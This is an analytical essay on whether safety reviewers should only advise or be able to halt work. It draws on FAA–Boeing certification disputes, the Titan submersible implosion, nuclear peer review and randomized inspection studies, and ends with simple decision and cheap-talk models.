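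Bahrami saw nothing wrong with the order of events. He said a manufacturer can build whatever it likes at its own financial risk, as long as it doesn't deliver anything the FAA has not approved. Boeing delivered none of the altered aircraft before approval. But 40 finished sets of wings created the kind of momentum toward approval that Justice Douglas worried about in the Fermi 1 case.

In October 2019, more than seven months after accepting the change, the FAA asked Boeing to quantify the risk of a fuel tank explosion in every version of the 787 so that it could decide whether to order corrections. DeFazio and Larsen asked how the FAA knew that the aircraft were safe to fly in the meantime. A second look was sensible, but the figures would have been more useful in February, when the specialists and managers were disagreeing about that risk.

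In another 787 dispute, later events did test the engineer's advice. Collins testified that during the aircraft's original certification, an FAA engineer had proposed enclosing its lithium batteries in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which approved the batteries without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced fire or smoke within weeks of each other. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container. The engineer was right in this case, but it doesn't show how often overruled engineers are right, because nobody keeps a list of the objections that managers were right to overrule.

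### Why MCAS was a different failure

In the disputes over the cable and the foil, FAA managers knew what their specialists thought and overruled them. The two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In this case, most of the FAA staff who might have objected to MCAS did not know enough about it to do so.

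The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the gaps in their knowledge:

- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of Boeing's authorised representatives approved this. (Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The record shows that this applied only inside the company.)
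- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Several representatives knew of this result and did not tell the FAA, since no specific rule required them to.
- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful without notifying the FAA office that oversaw the company. Hours after approving the redesign, it asked a different FAA group to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. That group agreed without knowing about the redesign.

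The FAA shares some of the blame. Its own test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected their flights, but they did not tell the other offices. Still, a stronger right of dissent for specialists would not have helped much, because the specialists had not heard about the redesign.

After the first crash, FAA managers learned enough about the danger to make their own decision about it. In December 2018 the agency estimated that the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct it. That estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, as DeFazio recounted in *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a hearing record from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

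### The case for the managers

FAA managers have the legal right to overrule their specialists, and the House staff accepted this. The right makes sense because specialists disagree and somebody has to decide. If every specialist had a veto, the most cautious one would set the standard for each part of the aircraft.

The standards also leave room for judgement. A requirement to "minimize" a hazard sets no number, so competent engineers can differ about when the remaining danger is small enough. Because the rules accept an equivalent level of safety, a company may comply in a way the specialist did not have in mind. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. DeFazio and Larsen themselves allowed that the two decisions might have reasonable explanations.

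The evidence against the managers is also selective. Whistleblowers brought some of it to the committee, and staff who already believed that the FAA favoured Boeing chose which cases to present. A survey of the FAA's safety organisation found that 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the organisation's staff answered the survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. Among all respondents, 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

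These arguments justify giving managers the final decision, but they don't excuse a poor answer to the specialists. In the rudder case, a panel's findings supported the specialists, but the reply they received was about procedure. The FAA also answered Boeing's appeal within a week, but took fifteen months after the issue paper to give the specialists a final ruling.

### What Congress changed in 2020

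In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed both the information that never reached the FAA and the objections that managers set aside.

The U.S. Code now requires the maker of an airliner to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The company must also report later design changes that would materially alter its submission. Both duties apply even when the FAA has delegated the certification work. A company that knowingly breaks them faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for an aircraft manufacturer, but its staff can no longer claim that no rule required them to disclose such a system.

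The FAA also changed how it treats manufacturers' delegated staff. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes an October 2021 instruction requiring FAA employees to approve or reject each new representative at companies that certify designs. Under a 2022 policy, companies must investigate every allegation of interference with these representatives and report the results to the FAA, and the representatives may speak to FAA certification officials at any time. Because the company still investigates itself, the right to speak directly to the FAA is probably the stronger protection. The law also requires "cooling off periods" for certification staff who move between the FAA and industry, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*.

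For technical disputes, Congress told the FAA to set up an appeal process that works like this:

1. An FAA certification employee or a manufacturer who is directly involved in a dispute can appeal a decision as mistaken or inconsistent with the rules.
2. FAA staff review the appeal first. If it goes further, managers and the Associate Administrator for Aviation Safety consider it.
3. The Associate Administrator must issue a written decision that gives the grounds.
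4. Either side can then appeal to the head of the FAA, who may decline to hear the case. No court can review the outcome.

While an appeal is open, senior certification officials may not discuss it privately with the company unless they disclose the conversation in the public record. If a Boeing employee lobbied the Associate Administrator today during an appeal like the one over the foil, the FAA would have to publish the date, the subject and the names of those involved. The FAA must also send Congress a yearly summary of the appeals it has resolved. According to the notes to the U.S. Code, a 2024 law moved the end of that requirement from 2025 to 2028.

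Under this process, the specialists in the rudder dispute could have demanded a decision with reasons. But the law does not require the FAA to delay certification while an appeal is pending, and FAA managers still decide the appeal.

### An expert panel with 53 recommendations

The same law ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety management and its delegated staff. In January 2023, the FAA appointed 24 experts from NASA, unions, airlines, other manufacturers and its own staff. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. Their report for the FAA, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

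The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised representatives, which reduced the opportunities to interfere with them, but managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. A representative who can contact the FAA directly may therefore still hesitate to do so.

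The panel could only advise, so Boeing could have declined its recommendations. The panel asked Boeing to write an action plan within six months, and expected the FAA to reinforce the recommendations "as appropriate". The recommendations gained more force because of an accident that the panel was not investigating. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, which fills an unused exit, had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In February Mike Whitaker, who then led the FAA, gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems. According to his testimony on the U.S. Department of Transportation website, he required the plan to address the panel's recommendations too, and Boeing delivered it on 30 May. Boeing could not easily ignore his instruction, because the FAA certifies its aircraft.

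In September 2024 the FAA stated in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 recommendations. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA said it was tracking the completion of each one but did not say how many were complete, and there seems to be no later public count.

The best available sign of progress is the FAA's decision to let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The agency did so because it was confident that this was safe, and it said it would keep assessing Boeing's safety culture. This evidence is indirect, because the decision concerns whether each aircraft matches its approved design. It shows little about whether an engineer who objects to the design itself would now get a better hearing.

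## Voluntary and mandatory review compared

Boeing cannot deliver an airliner until the FAA approves it. OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, a submersible that no government or independent body had approved. On 18 June 2023, *Titan* imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the pilot and OceanGate's chief executive.

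Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, but *Titan* had a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), OceanGate never found out how many dives the cylinder could survive. The report also documents years of warnings.

### Warnings that could not stop a dive

In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations inspected the first *Titan* hull and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He wanted the company to address them before putting the submersible through trials. The next day he argued his case in a two-hour meeting, where Rush called the director's view of the right approach "fundamentally opposite" to his own. Four days later OceanGate fired him.

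His inspection report was only advisory, and it went to the man who could dismiss him. He then complained to OSHA under a law that protects seamen from retaliation when they report safety problems. That law covers how an employer treats the person who complained, so OSHA could have ruled in his favour without anyone examining the hull.

The complaint could still have alerted the Coast Guard, which does regulate submersibles. An OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer in February, but the officer never received the message. In June OceanGate sued the former director for giving OSHA confidential information. The investigator had a backlog and never started on the case, and in December the director withdrew his complaint because of the emotional toll of the legal fight. The Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity. It thinks early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with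 the rules or give up on reaching the *Titanic*.

People outside the company had even less power. After a conference in February 2018, more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow established industry practice. They hoped to send it through the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, but the society decided that the letter fell outside its by-laws. A draft reached Rush anyway, and he telephoned the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain and say he was leaving. The chairman told him he had never paid to join. The society therefore could not threaten to expel him, and he did not need its approval to dive.

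In April 2019, Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, took three people to 3,760 metres off the Bahamas in the submersible Titan. One of them, who owned and piloted his own submersible, heard noises like gunshots and wrote to Rush that part of Titan's hull might be breaking down. He asked what result would make Rush stop. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives, but did not say what would make him stop.

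OceanGate's director of engineering was also worried, because the hull seemed to flex too much, and he refused to approve that summer's *Titanic* expedition. By his account, his refusal forced Rush to schedule more test dives. Before one of them, a pilot shone a light behind the hull's lining and found a crack about four feet long.

The engineering director had in effect placed a hold, and it may well have saved lives. But the hold depended on Rush continuing to ask for his approval. Rush fired him in July, and the company told its customers that the expedition was cancelled because the support ship had withdrawn, without mentioning the crack. OceanGate built a second hull, and when a later engineering director left in early 2023, Rush left the post empty, so nobody at the company had the job of approving the hull that season.

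### The company's own rules and sensors

OceanGate's safety manual allowed the mission director, who ran each dive from the surface, to cancel a dive if conditions were unsafe. It also required the company to cancel any dive with three "strikes", its term for significant safety problems. The investigators found no dive that OceanGate had cancelled because of accumulated strikes.

In July 2021 *Titan* was at the wreck when the motors that released its weights failed. The mission director repeatedly ordered the crew to drop the whole weight tray so that the submersible could rise. Rush overruled the director because the company had no spare tray, and losing this one could disrupt later expeditions. He wanted the submersible to sit on the seabed for up to 24 hours until metal parts corroded and released the emergency weights. The crew eventually shook some weights loose and kept the tray.

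Rush was the chief executive, the main pilot and, according to several employees, the safety officer by default. He also took the risk himself, like the Navy designers who join a submarine's sea trials. But sharing a danger only makes people careful if they believe it is real, and Rush seems to have believed that *Titan* was safe.

He believed this because carbon fibre makes noises as it breaks, and OceanGate had fitted the hull with acoustic sensors that were supposed to warn the pilot in time to surface. The company also fitted gauges that measured how the hull deformed under pressure. A University of Washington engineer who had worked on the system told investigators that it was useful for checking between dives whether the hull was still fit, but was not designed to predict a failure during a dive.

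In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as *Titan* neared the surface after its 80th dive, and from then on the hull deformed differently under the same pressure. Plotting the hull's strain against depth would have shown the change, but OceanGate plotted it against time and missed it. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) criticises the company's analysis and, as quoted by Good Morning America, concludes that *Titan* needed to come out of service immediately after that dive. An outside inspector with access to the strain data could have caught the problem months before the implosion.

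### A legal requirement that nobody enforced

That inspector would normally have come from a classification society, a private organisation that checks vessels against its own technical rules. The American Bureau of Shipping classed OceanGate's first submersible, *Antipodes*. Rush never had *Titan* classed and claimed that classification societies impeded innovation.

He was partly right. Technical rules tend to lag behind new materials, and a classification society with little experience of carbon-fibre hulls might have been slow to approve one. But an unfamiliar material needs more testing. Apart from pressure-chamber tests, OceanGate tested the second hull in only 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking passengers to about 3,800 metres.

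Classification is voluntary unless a government requires it. The Bahamas requires it, and its maritime authority told OceanGate so in 2019. The company never replied and never registered *Titan* anywhere, although its lawyer claimed in a 2021 letter to a US court that the submersible was registered in the Bahamas.

*Titan* escaped review even though review was mandatory. Under US regulations, a submersible that carries even one paying passenger needs a Coast Guard inspection certificate, and the Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate had broken this rule. A Coast Guard reservist who worked for OceanGate had told Rush in 2017 that the planned dives would be illegal. He testified that Rush said he would operate in international waters and, if the Coast Guard confronted him, would "buy a congressman". OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists" and never applied for a certificate.

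No one made it apply, either. The Coast Guard had no office or named official responsible for submersibles, and it had not updated its main guidance on them since 1993. Its inspection manual contradicted Coast Guard regulations by treating submersibles with six or fewer passengers as exempt from inspection. Canada's transport department knew that *Titan* was operating out of St. John's, Newfoundland, but not that it was unregistered, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026.

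The Coast Guard attributes the strong safety record of commercial submersibles to the established protocols for deep-sea work. So voluntary classification may have worked well for the companies that accepted it. But the company most likely to refuse an inspection may also be the one that most needs it.

### What has changed since *Titan*

The main practical change so far is in how the two US agencies handle complaints. OSHA now sends every seaman's complaint to a group inbox that Coast Guard staff monitor around the clock, so a warning should no longer go unread because one email was lost. The agencies have also begun joint training.

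The larger changes are still recommendations. The Coast Guard's investigators made 17, according to *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The NTSB made four more to the Coast Guard. The NTSB wants a panel of experts to study submersibles like *Titan*, and then US regulations based on the panel's findings. There seems to be no new binding US rule yet.

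The International Maritime Organization (IMO) issued Circular 981 in 2001 as guidance on passenger submersibles. It is binding only in countries that write it into their own law. The NTSB wants it made mandatory, gCaptain reports, and so does the Canadian board.

In April 2026 Canada's transport department published a bulletin that sets out its requirements for passenger submersibles and adds a duty to report dives. The Canadian board welcomed the bulletin but pointed out that nobody can enforce it. It recommended that the department make the circular mandatory for every crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, operates in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship. That rule would have covered *Titan* because its support ship, the *Polar Prince*, was Canadian, even though the wreck lies outside Canadian waters.

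### Consent in private spaceflight

OceanGate's passengers signed waivers that described *Titan* as experimental and listed death among the risks. They received a draft in advance but signed only after paying and travelling to the port. The company had not told earlier customers about the cracked hull, and it added the first hull's 49 dives to the second hull's record, so a passenger who believed that record could not have judged the danger.

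The United States also relies on consent to protect people on private spaceflights, though with firmer disclosure rules. A company needs an FAA licence to launch, and the licence includes binding requirements to protect the public. FAA regulations cap the expected number of public casualties at 1 in 10,000 per launch, but the licence has no comparable limit for the people on board.

With few exceptions, federal law forbids the FAA to regulate the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains that the agency checks that vehicles meant to carry people operate as intended, and sets qualifications and training for the flight crew. The main exception lets the FAA restrict a design feature or practice that killed or seriously injured someone aboard a licensed flight, or nearly did. The company must tell passengers about the risks in writing and inform them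 that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe.

Congress created this ban in 2004 as a "learning period" for a new industry and has extended it several times. It now ends on 1 January 2028. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that the FAA considered itself and the industry ready for regulation, while the major industry groups wanted to wait until the industry was more mature.

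The industry's argument is more reasonable for spaceflight than it was for submersibles. Companies use quite different spacecraft and have flown few people, so an early rule could lock in a design that later proves worse. The people aboard have also chosen to go, unlike those living under the flight path. But a 2023 assessment for the FAA by the research firm RAND found that the industry's voluntary standards still needed significant work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. RAND recommended letting the ban expire while work on the standards continued.

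The safety record doesn't settle the question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, no passenger or government astronaut had died on a US commercial flight by May 2025, although a crew member died in a 2014 test of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. The GAO reports 38 commercial operations with people aboard from 2018 to 2023. As a rough rule, after *n* flights without a fatal accident, the true fatal accident rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 38 flights, that is nearly 8%, which would be far too high for any airline.

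In 2023 the FAA estimated that it might need about five years to publish a final rule. If it still needs that long after the ban ends, binding rules for the people aboard would arrive around 2033.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The best argument for voluntary review comes from the US nuclear power industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US operator belongs to it. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard account of how INPO works. Its title refers to the main reason INPO works, which is that after Three Mile Island each company knew an accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

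About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work and know from their own plants what to look for. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the reports confidential, which helps staff talk openly but prevents the public from checking the results.

INPO presents its ratings to the chief executives of all the companies at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant sits among rivals who know its rating. The embarrassment makes a poor rating harder for a plant manager to accept than if only the inspectors knew about it. The ratings also affect what operators pay to insure their plants through a mutual company that they own together. An operator that quit INPO would have trouble keeping that insurance.

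The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, but INPO cannot. Rees shows how much this matters in the case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner a scathing assessment of its corporate management, and this peer pressure helped force out the company's top executives.

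It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made the industry. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s, but over the same period the Commission tightened its rules, companies gained experience, and some plants closed. Every US operator joined INPO, so there are no non-member plants in the country for comparison. Neither INPO nor the Commission prevented the near miss at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers in 2002 found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

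Other industries have tried to copy the model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the presidential commission on the disaster recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. It warned that oil companies compete more fiercely and guard more secrets than electric utilities do. It also said that the main trade association should not run the institute because the association lobbies for the industry. In 2011, the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within that association.

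The submersible professionals who wrote to Rush had a motive much like the nuclear operators', since a disaster would damage their reputations too. But they could not rate his company, raise his insurance premiums or count on a regulator to intervene.

### A voluntary programme without sanctions

The chemical industry tried voluntary reform with much weaker pressure on companies to comply. After a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main US chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes that its members had to adopt. In the program's early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association had no real penalty for those that did not.

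In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They used government data on more than 3,000 US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's toxic emissions, weighted by how harmful the chemicals were, with the emissions expected for a plant of its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members' plants improved more slowly than non-members' plants.

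King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires. Their data fit that explanation but can't prove it. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. The companies also reported their own emissions, and the study did not compare members with companies in a programme that had sanctions.

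Two later papers by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the companies' choice to join. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme, which supports the earlier finding. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that the same programme cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

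One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and halts its production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Even without sanctions, a voluntary programme may help companies do what already suits them. The accident estimate is less secure than it looks, because it uses regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which companies would join and assumes that this pressure affected accidents only through membership. A company under pressure about pollution might well also repair leaky valves, which could reduce accidents whether or not it joined.

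### Random inspections in California

The best evidence on mandatory review comes from workplace inspections, because regulators have sometimes chosen the workplaces at random. California's safety agency did this in some hazardous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

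Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces over the following four years, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Inspections did not detectably reduce employment or sales or put companies out of business, although a study of this size could miss a small effect.

This is much stronger evidence than the chemical study provides, because the employers did not choose to be inspected. But the inspectors pointed out hazards, ordered corrections and could impose fines, and the study measures the combined effect. It does not show whether employers would have fixed the same hazards on advice alone. Employers who were not inspected also faced the same laws and knew that an inspector might come one day, so the study measures only what an actual visit added to the effect of that threat.

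*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by the same three authors, examined federal OSHA inspections that the agency had assigned partly at random. It found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of about 9%. The California figure is unlikely to have been a fluke, since the two programmes had almost the same result.

Some of the effect of enforcement seems to come from publicity. Johnson found in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that when OSHA issued a press release about a large penalty, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres later committed 73% fewer violations. He calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to get the same effect. The other employers had received no order themselves, but they were reading about a fine, and a press release about ignored advice might have worried them less.

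### Who pays the auditor

Private auditors, unlike government inspectors, often get their income from the plants they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

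The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- a separate team measured the pollution again at some of the factories to check the audits;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

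Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. Many reported readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports.

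The audits were mandatory for both groups, and the regulator had the same powers over both, so the difference must come from the auditors' new terms. The researchers changed those terms together, so nobody can say whether independent payment mattered more than the repeat measurements. The study also concerns pollution that a second team can measure the next day, which makes a false report much easier to catch than a false opinion about whether a new kind of hull will crack.

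A customer can also limit a voluntary review without falsifying any readings, by deciding which questions to pay for, as OceanGate did with the structural analysis firm Collier Aerospace. Collier calculated comfortable safety margins for *Titan*'s second hull, using material strengths that OceanGate supplied. It did not do fatigue analysis, and when it asked about fatigue, OceanGate answered that the acoustic sensors would detect any damage. Collier later offered to compare its model more closely with the test results, and OceanGate declined. Companies that submit AI models for voluntary testing can limit their testers in the same way.

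Independent review doesn't achieve much if no one acts on the findings. The same four economists ran a related experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator's own staff inspected randomly chosen factories about twice as often as before. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that the extra visits found more violations but barely reduced average pollution. The regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, which it was already fairly good at finding.

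None of these studies compares a binding finding with an advisory one. King and Lenox compared companies inside a programme with companies outside it, Levine and his colleagues compared a visit with no visit, and the Gujarat audit experiment compared two ways of hiring the auditor. To isolate the effect of binding force, someone would have to send the same reviewers to similar plants and let them stop work at a randomly chosen half. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a regulator who did would have to tell the reviewers that at the other plants they could only write a letter about any danger they found.

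## When the reviewer should decide and when only advise

Without such an experiment, anyone designing a safety review has to rely on argument, helped by some fairly simple mathematics, to decide whether the reviewer should only advise or be able to impose a hold. Both sides have good arguments, but each argument assumes something about the manager or the reviewer that is sometimes false.

### The case for advice

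People tell an adviser things they would hide from someone who can stop their project. INPO's confidentiality helps nuclear staff talk openly, whereas Boeing staff avoided presenting MCAS to the FAA as a new function. But an adviser who depends on candour sees only what people choose to share. The Navy's submarine reviewers depend on candour much less, because they can refuse approval if a test record is missing. Candour matters most for worries that leave no record, so an organisation might reasonably have both a reviewer who can stop a project over missing records and a confidential adviser who has no power over it.

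Managers may also consider harms that a safety reviewer might not, including those caused by delay. The FAA argued that requiring seats for infants would lead families to drive instead, which is more dangerous, and a power station that stays shut in a cold week may leave people without heat. This is a good reason to give the decision to someone who weighs all the harms, but a project manager often doesn't, since he bears the full consequences of a delay and only part of those of an accident. A senior official with no stake in the schedule could weigh them better, and an organisation can arrange this by letting only that official lift the hold.

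Having to persuade someone can lead a reviewer to investigate more broadly. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, models an expert who chooses what to investigate. If the expert will make the decision, he learns only what serves his own aims. If he can only advise, the decision-maker discounts advice based on such one-sided information, so under some conditions the expert does better to learn things that are equally useful to both of them. An engineer who cannot order a hold therefore has a reason to find out whether the plant could run safely at lower pressure until the new valve arrives.

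Another argument for advisory review is that one person should be accountable. If a project needs two signatures, the manager can say after an accident that the safety staff approved it, and the reviewer can say that she only checked the records. But giving one person the decision doesn't ensure that he is well informed. The senior officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch had not heard of the engineers' objection. A hold with a proper waiver process can make responsibility clearer than advice does, because someone has to sign a waiver accepting the risk.

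Finally, an adviser is free to recommend the ideal. The NTSB can ask for a seat for every infant without first calculating the cost, because the FAA will do that. If the Board's recommendations were binding, it would have to calculate the cost itself, and it might keep quiet about dangers it could not yet prove. This argument is hard to answer, since any reviewer whose findings bind loses some of that freedom. The best remedy is probably to let the reviewer hold work only over written requirements and advise on everything else.

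### The case for a hold, with invented numbers

The case for letting the reviewer impose a hold is that managers sometimes go ahead when they shouldn't, because they gain personally from the risk, are in a hurry, or are too optimistic. Some invented numbers show how each of these can lead a manager to overrule a sound recommendation.

Suppose that 2% of projects have a fatal defect, meaning one that will cause an accident unless someone stops the work and fixes it. The reviewer flags 80% of the real defects, but also 10% of the sound designs. Out of 1,000 projects, 20 have the defect and she flags 16 of them. She also flags 98 of the 980 sound ones. The chance that a flagged project really has the defect is therefore

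16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 0.14.

About six flags in seven are false alarms, but stopping is right if an accident does 20 times as much harm as a delay. If a delay counts as 1 unit of harm, going ahead after a flag causes 0.14 × 20, or about 2.8 units, on average.

Now suppose the manager bears the whole cost of a delay but only a quarter of the cost of an accident, because the rest falls on workers, neighbours and insurers. He expects going ahead to cost him about 0.7, which is less than the delay's cost of 1, so he overrules the reviewer, even though the expected cost to everyone combined is greater than the cost of the delay. A hold would prevent this, but so would making him bear more than about 36% of the accident's cost, since he would then choose to stop. Fines and insurance premiums can achieve that in ordinary cases, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and a large accident may cost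 far more than that.

Deadline pressure affects the other side of the comparison, the loss from delay. If missing the launch date would damage the manager's career, he may lose 3 from a delay even though the loss to everyone together is only 1. He will then go ahead even if he bears the full 2.8. A hold takes the decision away from him, but the reviewer can feel the same pressure, especially if she works for the same company.

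An optimistic manager overrules her even when his interests match everyone else's. Suppose he believes that only 0.5% of projects have a fatal defect. The same flag raises his estimate to just under 4%, and he expects a loss of about 0.8 from going ahead. Making him liable for accidents won't help, because he already expects to bear the full loss and thinks an accident is unlikely. Stockton Rush, for example, was aboard *Titan* when it imploded. Optimism is therefore a better reason for a hold than private gain, as long as the reviewer's estimate is more accurate than the manager's. Sometimes the reviewers are complacent too, as the Navy found in the 1980s.

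### When a hold does harm

The result depends heavily on how often the reviewer flags a sound design. The next table varies this rate and keeps the other numbers the same, with the manager again bearing a quarter of the accident cost.

| Sound designs flagged | Chance that a flag is right | Expected cost of going ahead | Manager's share | What a hold does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 4.9 | 1.2 | Nothing, since he would stop anyway |
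| 10% | 14% | 2.8 | 0.7 | Prevents a bad decision |
| 30% | 5% | 1.0 | 0.3 | Roughly breaks even |
| 50% | 3% | 0.6 | 0.2 | Does more harm than good |

At the 50% rate, the reviewer would stop 506 of 1,000 projects to prevent 16 accidents. The delays would cost 506 units, more than the 320 units the accidents would have cost.

With this manager, a hold improves decisions when the reviewer flags between about 6.5% and 31% of sound designs. Below that range he follows her advice out of self-interest, and above it he is right to overrule her. But a more accurate reviewer can't make up for every conflict of interest, because a manager who bore less than a twentieth of the accident cost would ignore even a reviewer who was never wrong.

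The range also depends on how much an accident costs relative to a delay. If an accident cost 200 times as much, stopping would be right even if the reviewer flagged every design, because the average unexamined project would have an expected accident cost four times the cost of a delay. The organisation should then question whether to run such projects at all.

A change in the rules may also change the error rates. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) models two people who must both approve a project before it can proceed. The one who is biased towards approval votes for it on weaker evidence than he would need if he were deciding alone, because the other might still reject it. A manager under a hold could relax in the same way and leave the reviewer to catch the problems. Similarly, a reviewer can flag every small doubt if work stops only when the manager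 agrees with her, but she has to be more selective if she can stop the plant by herself.

### Why a biased adviser is vague

A flag is a yes-or-no signal, but many safety questions are about degree, such as how many test dives a hull needs. Crawford and Sobel built the standard economic model of advice on such questions in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They showed that an adviser whose aims differ from the listener's in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

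In the simplest version, the right amount of caution is a number *x* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the reviewer knows *x*. The manager wants to choose *x*, and the reviewer wants him to choose *x* + *b*, where *b* is her bias towards caution. Each loses the square of the distance between his choice and their own ideal. Her message has no direct effect on her loss and he can't check it, which is why economists call it cheap talk.

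If the manager hands her the decision, she chooses *x* + *b* and he loses *b*² every time.

Advice is more complicated. Take *b* = 0.1, so she wants him to choose *x* + 0.1. If she reports an exact number and he believes it, she gains by adding 0.1. Once he learns to subtract 0.1, she gains by adding more, so no exact number stays believable. A rough report can be believable because she can't exaggerate it slightly. Suppose she says "low" when *x* is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and he then chooses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If *x* is 0.2, she would like him to choose 0.3. Saying "high" would move him to 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so she tells the truth.

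A larger bias allows fewer ranges. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the condition: the number of ranges, *N*, is at most the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. With that many ranges, the manager's average loss from advice is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first part is what he would lose if the ranges were all the same width. The second part is what he loses in addition because her bias makes the widths unequal.

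| Bias *b* | Ranges *N* | Loss if she decides | Loss if she advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
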